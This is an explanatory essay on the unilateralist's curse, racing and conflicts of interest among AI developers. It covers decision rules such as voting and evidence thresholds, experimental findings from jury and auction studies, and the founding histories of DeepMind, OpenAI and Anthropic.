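The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. This is nearly true of publishing a dangerous method, since readers learn the same thing from any author, but much less true of building a powerful model. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems. If the most optimistic company is also the least careful, the step will do more harm than the average value suggests, but if it is the most careful, the step may do less harm or even some good.

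However, each company has to judge its own carefulness and is tempted to overrate it. If V* is really −1 for all five companies, but each thinks its own precautions make the step half a unit better than it is, the chance that at least one acts rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

Whether the actors share goals is harder to check. If they want different things, their judgements of a step vary more, so someone is more likely to favour it. For example, if the actors' values vary as much as their errors do, the chance that at least one of five acts rises from 58 to about 75 per cent. But then it is less clear that the step happens *too* often, because the actors would disagree about its value even if they knew all its effects. Another comment on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* makes this objection.

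AI companies say they want similar things, and they all also want revenue. The desire for revenue pushes them all towards action more than it makes their values differ. If it distorts their estimates, more companies will act, as with the optimism described above, and a majority vote among them will not remove the distortion.

The number of actors is often unknown, but the naive actors in the model ignore it. An outsider who thinks one actor and five actors are equally likely should put the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 at 37 per cent, slightly below the 40 per cent for exactly three actors. Anyone who wants to correct for the curse, however, needs at least a rough count.

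Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that after DeepSeek's success there was also one in China. If the companies' errors are independent, adding one company raises the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 from 40–58 per cent to 50–65 per cent. The number of actors also depends on the step, since far more people can publish an idea than can train a leading model. Some actors are also easy to overlook. According to Bostrom and colleagues, until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it.

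Finally, the curse applies only when one actor's decision is enough to determine the outcome. Armstrong accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often prevent this. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse would matter most where society had no such protection, and in 2016 gave "future—not current" AI as an example. Some checks have appeared since then. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the US government was pushed into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry in April 2026 by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos model. A gatekeeper can block a dangerous model's release only if it learns about the model in time and has the power to intervene.

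### Is it a curse, a race or a conflict of interest?

An actor under the curse takes a harmful step because it wrongly believes the step is good. In a race, an actor may know that everyone would be better off if nobody took the step, but take it because others will. *Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), shows how this can happen without any mistaken estimates. Several teams of differing skill compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses how careful to be. More care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. Unlike actors under the curse, the teams mind losing. The model's term for how much they mind is "enmity", which is 0 if a team does not care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for the team as a disaster.

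Suppose that no team knows its own skill or any other team's, and that being completely careless gives a team as much advantage as being the most skilled rather than the least. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With an enmity of 0.5, it falls to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. The teams understand the danger perfectly, but they cut corners because of what they would lose if another team won.

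More information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn exactly how skilled they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams in a close race benefit from skimping on safety. But under the unilateralist's curse, pooling evidence about whether the step is harmful usually helps, since it corrects the most optimistic estimate. The effect of sharing information between companies therefore depends on whether the information is about the danger or about who is ahead.

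Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a bigger potential catastrophe may not slow a race. A disaster would hurt a developer whether the developer or a rival caused it. If the rival will deploy its system anyway, the developer faces the same potential harm whether it acts or waits, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. The prize for being first still does, so rational developers may deploy a system even when they expect it to do more harm than good.

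This depends on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is already speeding ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models countries that set policy in response to a rival's, and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium once the possible harm from uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs what they expect to gain from racing. A large enough danger can therefore deter a country whose rival might match its restraint, but it has much less effect on a country that expects its rival to go ahead regardless.

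People at AI companies now mostly describe their situation as a race. Axios reported that the employees who signed the 2026 statement said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes. If these people mean what they say, correcting their estimates would not be enough to stop them, because they already think the pace is too fast. Amodei accordingly committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but said that limits on the speed of progress would need agreement across the industry.

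An actor with a conflict of interest may act too often even when its estimates are accurate and it has no rival, because it gains from the step while other people bear much of the harm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this concern about Amodei's plan, noting that Anthropic was leading the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. These facts are a reason not to let a company with so much at stake decide on its own how fast the industry should move, though they do not show that the plan is wrong or that Amodei is insincere.

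One way to tell the three apart is by what would make the actor stop. Someone subject to the unilateralist's curse might stop after hearing why the others held back. A company in a race might stop if it could see its rivals stopping too, and a company with a conflict of interest might stop if it had to pay for the harm. Real decisions can involve all three. A company that profits from a step may sincerely come to believe the step is good for the world, and competition gives it less time to check whether that is true.

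## What should an actor do when any of several could act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the curse. It applies in a unilateralist situation, where each of several actors can bring about or block the same outcome without the others' agreement. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. An actor can do this by sharing evidence with the others before deciding, by requiring stronger evidence before acting alone, or by keeping its own opinion but letting a group or another person decide.

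### Talking first

People often disagree because they know different things, so the obvious remedy is to share what they know. If five actors with independent errors each rely on their own estimate of a step worth −1, the chance that at least one takes it is 58 per cent. If they pool their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs must agree once each knows the other's conclusion and both know that they know it. In theory, then, talking should end the disagreement. But real people start with different beliefs, and Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often survive a full briefing and a long discussion.

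Some actors cannot consult the others because they do not know who the others are. In other cases, consulting would reveal information that may need to stay secret. For example, a researcher who has found a way to make a virus more dangerous cannot ask every other virologist for an opinion without spreading the method.

### Demanding stronger evidence

Experienced bidders at auctions allow for the winner's curse by bidding less than they think the object is worth. They ask what it would be worth if they won, since winning means that everyone else valued it less. An actor in a unilateralist situation can reason the same way by assuming that nobody else would act, so that its own choice decides the outcome.

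To work out how much caution this requires, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of such steps averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor estimates a step's value with an error whose standard deviation is also 1, and takes the step only if the estimate is above a threshold that all the actors share. The threshold with the best average result is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

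The figure of 0.54 comes from two corrections. Suppose one of the two actors estimates the step's value at exactly 0.54. Estimates vary as much through error as through real differences between steps, so on average half of a high estimate is error, and the actor should expect the step to be worth 0.27. But the actor's choice matters only if the other actor holds back, which means the other's estimate is below 0.54. Accounting for that lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. With four actors, the choice matters only if all three others hold back, which is stronger evidence against the step, so an estimate has to reach 1 before the step is worth taking.

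A threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four actors takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. The chance that at least one takes a step worth +1 is still 94 per cent. The extra caution therefore prevents most of the harm and loses little of the benefit.

However, an actor needs to know roughly how many others there are and how independent their errors are. If all the actors make exactly the same error, an actor learns nothing new from the others' reluctance and needs no extra caution. AI companies' errors are partly independent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations anyway, because the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number.

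### Letting someone else decide

An actor who cannot calculate a threshold can follow a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Keeping one's own opinion helps the group as well as the actor, because a vote contains much less information when all the voters have adopted the majority's view.

Their simplest example is that only the tallest actor may take the step. This works because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than anyone else's. It offers no protection if the tallest person happens to be wrong, though, and few people would accept it. A majority vote is more acceptable and also more accurate. The table compares the rules for five actors with independent errors:

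| Rule | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of taking a step worth +1 | Average gain if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99% | 0.21 |
| Only the tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above the best threshold, about 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Pool all the evidence | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

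Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.50, so a vote achieves nearly everything that full discussion could. A vote also requires much less of the actors, who only have to reveal which side they are on.

When a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor imagine one, and take the step only if it thinks a majority of those able to take it would approve. If everyone predicts the others' views correctly, this works as well as a real vote. But people tend to assume that others see things as they do, so an imagined vote helps only those who realise that they are unusually optimistic. If each of the five actors assumes that all the others agree with it, each optimist imagines winning the vote, and the chance that somebody takes the harmful step goes back up to 58 per cent.

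A real vote is also much less effective if somebody ignores it. Suppose four of the five actors accept the majority's verdict and the fifth acts on its own estimate. The chance that somebody takes the step worth −1 is then 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five comply and 58 per cent if all five act on their own estimates. The other four therefore still reduce the risk a lot by complying, unless the fifth is much more optimistic than they are.

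Biologists have used a group procedure of this kind. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues use this as their example of actors creating a procedure where none existed.

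The moratorium kept the option of doing the research later, and the conference gave the pause an end and a purpose. The microbiologists could stop the work largely by agreeing among themselves, an advantage that AI companies may lack. They decided by consensus rather than by vote, which guards well against one optimist but can let one pessimist block a good step, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

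### Are existing institutions enough?

Actors can sometimes rely on existing laws and customs instead of inventing a procedure. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to those that would cancel the curse if everyone followed them. For example, after two studies that some people thought might help to develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice, although no law required it.

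Armstrong thinks that institutions often keep the curse in check. In international talks on pollution, for example, countries negotiate until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result, and they overrule the few weaker ones that still object. This process requires them to exchange information and estimates. Courts, markets and universities are designed to get good results from people who are biased or mistaken. An entrepreneur with an idea that everyone else thinks is worthless will probably fail, but society benefits when many such people try.

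That defence of entrepreneurs works when failure mainly hurts the entrepreneur and the investors. Armstrong accepts that it does not hold for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies. In the 1920s, governments were not equipped to control pollution, so nobody could stop the makers of leaded petrol when it proved harmful. Armstrong thinks the makers should therefore have taken much more care.

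He also thinks large technology companies should be more cautious than small ones. A large company can give a new product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product is popular, governments will find it hard to withdraw even if it harms many others. So a large company should not rely on its own first judgement, while a small one has less need to worry because regulators can more easily correct its mistakes. This distinction suits ordinary products better than AI models, because a small developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies any more than a large one can.

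### Would rational actors need a rule?

A rational actor who imagines the decisive case should not act on their own impression if everyone else acts on theirs. Suppose n researchers have made the same discovery, and each has a private impression of whether publishing it would do good. Beforehand, publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each impression is independently right with probability p. Publishing something bad is as harmful as keeping something good secret.

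Suppose every researcher publishes whenever their own impression is favourable, and consider one who has a favourable impression. If anyone else publishes, this researcher's choice makes no difference. It matters only if the other n − 1 all stay silent, which means that they all had unfavourable impressions. The one favourable impression cancels one of those, and n − 2 remain. The probability that publishing would do good is then

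1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)]

With five researchers whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, this probability is 1/28, or about 4 per cent. A researcher with a favourable impression should therefore stay silent, and can work this out without hearing from the others. This means that everyone acting on their own impression is not an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

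But everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a researcher learns nothing about the discovery from their silence. A researcher with a favourable impression then has a 75 per cent chance of being right and should publish.

There is an equilibrium between the two, in which a researcher with a favourable impression publishes with some probability s, and one with an unfavourable impression never does. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The others' silence is now weak evidence against publishing, and the correct s makes it just strong enough to cancel the researcher's own impression:

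[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − sp)/(1 − s(1 − p))]^(n−1) = 1

Here 1 − sp is the chance that another researcher stays silent if publishing would do good, and 1 − s(1 − p) is the chance if it would do harm. With 15 researchers and impressions that are 75 per cent accurate, s is about 15 per cent. Researchers can achieve this without randomising, because real impressions vary in strength and people who act only on their strongest ones will act only some of the time. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 have the same effect.

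If 15 naive researchers each follow their own impression, at least one publishes a harmful discovery 99 per cent of the time. If 15 rational researchers play the mixed equilibrium instead, that chance falls to 43 per cent, but they keep a good discovery secret 18 per cent of the time. These figures hardly change as the group grows. Overall, the 15 rational researchers are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a single researcher deciding alone.

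A majority vote among the 15 researchers would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. It does better than separate decisions because it counts every researcher's impression. When each decides alone, nobody can tell whether a researcher who stays silent thinks publication is harmful or thinks it is good but is holding back out of caution.

Even the rule that the tallest decides does better here than having each researcher reason separately, because it is wrong only as often as a single researcher. It is also an equilibrium. If the tallest researcher stays silent, a shorter one with a favourable impression can infer that the tallest had an unfavourable one. The two impressions offset each other, so the shorter researcher has no reason to break the rule.

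The balance also depends on how bad each mistake is. If publishing a harmful discovery is twice as bad as keeping a good one secret, rational members of a very large group publish a harmful discovery 18 per cent of the time and keep a good one secret 54 per cent of the time. They can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other, whereas a vote reduces both.

### Do people reason this way?

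Most laboratory evidence on reasoning from the decisive case comes from studies of juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can block a conviction, so a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who reasons this way may vote to convict despite having seen evidence of innocence. Feddersen, who developed this theory with Pesendorfer, argues that requiring unanimity can therefore lead to more convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones than majority rule (Kellogg Insight, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

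*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people voted against their own evidence when the jury had to be unanimous but not when a majority was enough. However, the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Guarnaschelli and her coauthors could explain both results with a model in which people make errors.

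A person who votes to convict against their own evidence may have thought about the case in which their vote is decisive, or may not want to be the one who lets the defendant go. Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out this second possibility in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, and they designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

Each participant in their experiment voted with two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and won $2 if the majority was right. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability the participant knew. The participant's vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, and they could disagree only if the ball was blue. So the best choice was always to vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar were red.

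Without feedback between rounds, 79 per cent of participants still failed to vote this way after several rounds. Detailed feedback reduced the figure only to 50 per cent. But when a new set of participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, just 22 per cent failed. Those who had succeeded then played the original version, with the votes hidden, and 79 per cent of them failed. People could learn from votes they saw, but had great difficulty when they had to imagine how others would have voted.

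How hard it is to reason correctly may depend on the details of the game. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many people reasoned correctly in several versions of the jury game but largely failed in another, perhaps because the other players' strategy there was hard to interpret.

Buyers make a similar mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reviews an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bids for a company worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than to the seller. Only the seller, played by a computer, knows the value, and it accepts any bid that is high enough. Acceptance therefore suggests a less valuable company, since the seller would have refused the same bid for a more valuable one. In one version, where the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller, the best bid was 3.00. A buyer who ignored what acceptance meant would bid 3.56, and people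 bid even more. In another version, the same mistake leads buyers to bid too little, and people did. This suggests that they were ignoring what acceptance meant and were not simply keen to buy.

A 2024 experiment by Lewis, Allen, Winter and Caviola tests the unilateralist's curse more directly. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer model based on that experiment, describes the game. A prize is in one of two boxes, and each player gets a private clue of known reliability. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. In Baldava's approximation of the results, players in a group of three insist on B only if their clue is at least 76 per cent reliable, on average, and that threshold is about right. In a group of 50 they require 77 per cent, when they should require about 97. Players are cautious, but they hardly adjust for the number of people who could act.

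Oil companies have done much better. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) looked at 1,260 areas of seabed off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, and compared the bids with what the oil and gas turned out to be worth. Where competition was strong, the areas that companies won with a bid of $1 million were worth about $5 million less, on average, than all the areas that attracted such a bid. That gap is the winner's curse, and most of the large companies allowed for it. Their winning bids were typically about a third of what the area was worth.

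Texaco was an exception and did not allow for the curse at all, and companies in general bid too much where they had few serious rivals, because they overestimated what the areas were worth. But the average winner paid $6.2 million for an area worth $10.5 million, in 1982 dollars. Oil companies had practice, expert staff and a financial reason to learn from their mistakes. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous method may face the choice only once, and other people suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

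*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports laboratory games in which actors wanted different amounts of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Groups of six teams chose how much to cool an imaginary world. Two teams in each group did best with a total of 2 units, two with 6 and two with 10. A total of 6 was best for the group, but the average total was 9.8, close to the amount preferred by the teams that wanted the most cooling.

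Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, ran similar games with 192 students in groups of three. In one version, the highest choice set the level for everyone, just as the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken under the unilateralist's curse. The average was 9.48, although 6 was again best for the group.

These players knew exactly how each level of cooling would affect everyone, so they were not making the errors of judgement that cause the curse. Their games are better evidence of what happens when one actor can impose its preference. Two attempted remedies had disappointing results. When Abatayo and colleagues let teams undo one another's cooling, the average fell to almost exactly 6, but the total varied so much between rounds that the groups earned only 34 per cent of the most they could have earned, down from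 82 per cent. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let players pay one another to hold back, which helped only modestly.

Esponda and Vespa's results are the most useful of these for AI. An AI company will probably draw the right conclusion if it knows that three others have examined a step and declined it, but probably not if it has to imagine them declining. Letting actors find out who has declined a step, and why, may therefore help more than teaching them the theory. For dangerous research, a trusted third party might have to keep the record of refusals, since a public refusal can reveal that there is something to find.

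### Whose view counts?

All of these procedures require deciding whose opinions count. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to take the step, mainly because they are often easy to identify. But these may be the people who think the step is a good idea, since those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it.

Suppose 100 qualified researchers independently judge whether to build a new kind of AI system whose true value is −1. On average, about 16 of them will overrate it enough to think it is worth building. If only those 16 found companies, each company will find that all its competitors agree with it, even though the full group of researchers would vote 84 to 16 against building. Real founders differ from other researchers in other ways too, but an AI company that consults only its rivals still leaves out many of the people who would have said no.

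Asking all qualified researchers corrects for that, provided they are not too similar. Armstrong criticises scientists who altered flu viruses in ways that could have made an accident catastrophic. They relied partly on reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, who were unlikely to notice a risk that the whole field tended to overlook. For AI, the group should therefore include qualified people whose careers do not depend on building more powerful models, such as specialists in computer security or public health.

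A vote among everyone affected would be fairer than a vote among only those able to act, since everyone affected bears the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could take a step that two of them favour, but that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. It seems wrong for two people's approval to settle the matter.

A vote among everyone affected may also be more accurate, depending on how much the voters know. If 10,001 people judge independently and each is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to about 2 per cent if each person is right only 49 per cent of the time. Most people learn about AI from the same few sources, so their votes may contain little more information than those sources do.

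The three groups could easily reach different verdicts on the same decision. For example, a company might want to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws. Rival companies might object because they sell access to similar models, or approve because they plan to do the same. Researchers might be divided between those who need the weights for their work and those who expect criminals to use them. The people affected include the owners of software the model would help protect and the victims of attacks it would make possible.

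Researchers are best placed to estimate how likely an attack is, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. A company could therefore ask independent experts about the danger and let a government or another body that represents the public decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

There is also a case for denying a vote to capable actors who won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each cool the planet. Four agree to be bound by a vote, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the result. It would be unfair to let the fifth country influence the others without being bound itself, and excluding it gives countries a reason to commit to the result. However, an excluded country can still act alone.

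The choice of group matters most for the strongest objection to the principle of conformity, that it would have stopped people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among that group would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider group, including members of the public, might have voted in favour.

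That reply is convincing only if Ellsberg had a reason to consult the wider group before he knew how the leak would turn out. Otherwise, anyone who wants to act alone can keep redefining the group until it agrees. An AI company could do the same by citing its competitors when they approve of a release and its users when the competitors don't. It can guard against this by deciding who is in the group and what share of them must agree before it asks anyone's opinion.

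Bostrom and colleagues also accept that the principle can do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They suggest that this may have been true of scholars who deferred to the Church before the Enlightenment. They expect the curse to be a greater danger in modern science, because it rewards people for being original and first.

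## Did the warning signs show when AI labs were founded?

Several of the companies now trying to build advanced AI, including DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024), had founders who feared it. In each case, a small group and its funders decided to start the company, and most other people who worried about AI heard about it afterwards.

### DeepMind, 2010

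Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI when few academics thought the goal respectable. In an online interview in June 2011, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century.

DeepMind's early investors had different reasons for backing it. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it, according to *DeepMind and Google* in the magazine 1843. Thiel had told the 2009 summit that he was less worried about a robot uprising than about superhuman AI taking too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who was worried about AI risk, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per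 cent.

At least one group had held back from building such a system for safety reasons. The Singularity Institute, which organised the summit, began in 2000 to build superhuman AI, then decided that somebody had to solve the safety problem first. But it had little money and might not have got far anyway. Most of the large technology companies, which had the means, held back because they thought AGI was a fantasy. Their inaction was evidence that DeepMind might fail, but not that it would do harm if it succeeded.

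DeepMind's founders got their main safeguard four years later, when Google bought the company and agreed to set up an ethics board. They then spent years asking Google for more legal independence but didn't get it.

### OpenAI, 2015

A lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders has made many of their early emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

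In June 2015 Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people and making safety a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it in unclear cases. In November he planned a rule requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These measures were ways to withhold a dangerous product, but nobody in the collection's 2015 emails discusses what to do if the lab made competition worse.

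Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. But the competition began before the launch. On the morning of 11 December, two hours before the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his recruits. OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each the next day. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. By February he was warning that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

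OpenAI's founders may have misjudged DeepMind. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reported that Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish". He was defending his old employer, but the case for OpenAI depended on DeepMind being a worse builder of AGI than OpenAI.

Few outsiders knew of the plan before the launch, so public objections came afterwards. Within four days, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would get to define the good outcome that OpenAI was aiming for, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) republished. Lin added that things could still go wrong without the profit motive.

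Two days later the blogger Scott Alexander published a longer objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. OpenAI had said it would share its work freely. Alexander imagined Dr Good, who tests an AI system for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr Good publishes the plans, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Openness lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". This is close to the unilateralist's curse, except that the least careful person decides instead of the most optimistic. Alexander said the danger depended on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from weak to superhuman systems. He thought OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control easy.

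The founders soon heard this objection themselves. A court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that on 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email, and within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting until then, and Musk answered "Yup".

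Sutskever's answer dealt with openness, which OpenAI could and later did reduce. It didn't address the possibility that a second well-funded lab would make both labs hurry, which the essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised in 2017. The essay argued that DeepMind, with a comfortable lead, could have stopped to check its work when it got close to something dangerous, but could not with a credible competitor behind it. However, the essay said it was more likely that neither lab was doing work relevant to superintelligence, and that OpenAI would then do harm mainly by drawing money and attention away from safety research.

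Well-informed people disagreed about openness, so a vote among them might not have stopped OpenAI. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need a certain scale of computing resources, which suggests that a careless person could not just download it and run it. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought openness about safety measures was probably good but that openness about source code and science could make the race to develop AI closer. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found disagreement within the AI safety community and thought people were right to fear a few developers gaining all the power to create AGI.

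The founders had at least thought about the risks. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong post reproducing the same emails, suspected that nobody in such circles ever rationally discusses what a project will do. Another commenter called that overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015.

### The promise to step aside

OpenAI made its clearest provision for changing course in its charter, published in April 2018, more than two years after its founding. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it said, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

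This promise was a serious attempt to make the founding partly reversible, because keeping it would remove a competitor just when competition was most dangerous. Its weakness was that OpenAI would judge whether the other project was careful enough, and OpenAI's founders had started the lab because they did not trust the leading project of the day. The promise also works best with one clear leader, because if three companies are equally close to AGI, it is not obvious which should stop.

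OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this promise and a cap on investors' returns as signs that the company's incentives were sound. The cap disappeared when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Under another safeguard, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, but this safeguard appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026).

In the same month, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and did not mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026) inferred from this in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, since the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But he doesn't say what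 would trigger such a period, so it would be even harder to show that OpenAI had broken this commitment than the one in the charter.

Outsiders have had little success holding OpenAI to its founding promises. Musk sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the original mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether they had abandoned it (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's original nonprofit still formally controls the company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign's assessment, only two of the nonprofit's 11 board members are not also on the company's board.

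### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. The founders believed that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, because some problems do not appear in weaker ones. Amodei has also argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety measures and governments eventually require them.

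The founders thought they had to hurry. One person who left told the journalist Karen Hao that the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". This was a real reason not to wait, since they might not have been able to afford to start one later. It also means they expected an expensive contest when they decided to enter it.

Critics say that Anthropic sped up the contest by giving OpenAI another competitor. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. The best evidence comes from late 2022. Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude early that year and held it back from the public for safety research. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours of the project and told his staff to get a chatbot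 ready as quickly as possible, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

OpenAI's managers had at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought the launch forward by about four months. These details come from anonymous sources, and the March date was never a firm plan. If the sources are right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI's launch even though it was careful with its own model and had released nothing, because OpenAI was reacting to what Anthropic might do next.

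Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders would have kept working on AI if they had stayed at OpenAI. Several of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT, and they might have gone on making OpenAI's models more powerful. OpenAI lost their skills when they left, which may have slowed it down. A fair comparison is therefore between two labs that split these researchers and one lab that has them all.

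Other people with similar worries made the opposite choice. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI around the time the Amodei group left, and did not move to Anthropic until 2024.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It later added a trust with the power to choose most of the directors. In 2023 it pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. These measures affect who controls the company and when it may release a model, but none sets a condition for leaving the race. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests.

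### Safe Superintelligence, 2024

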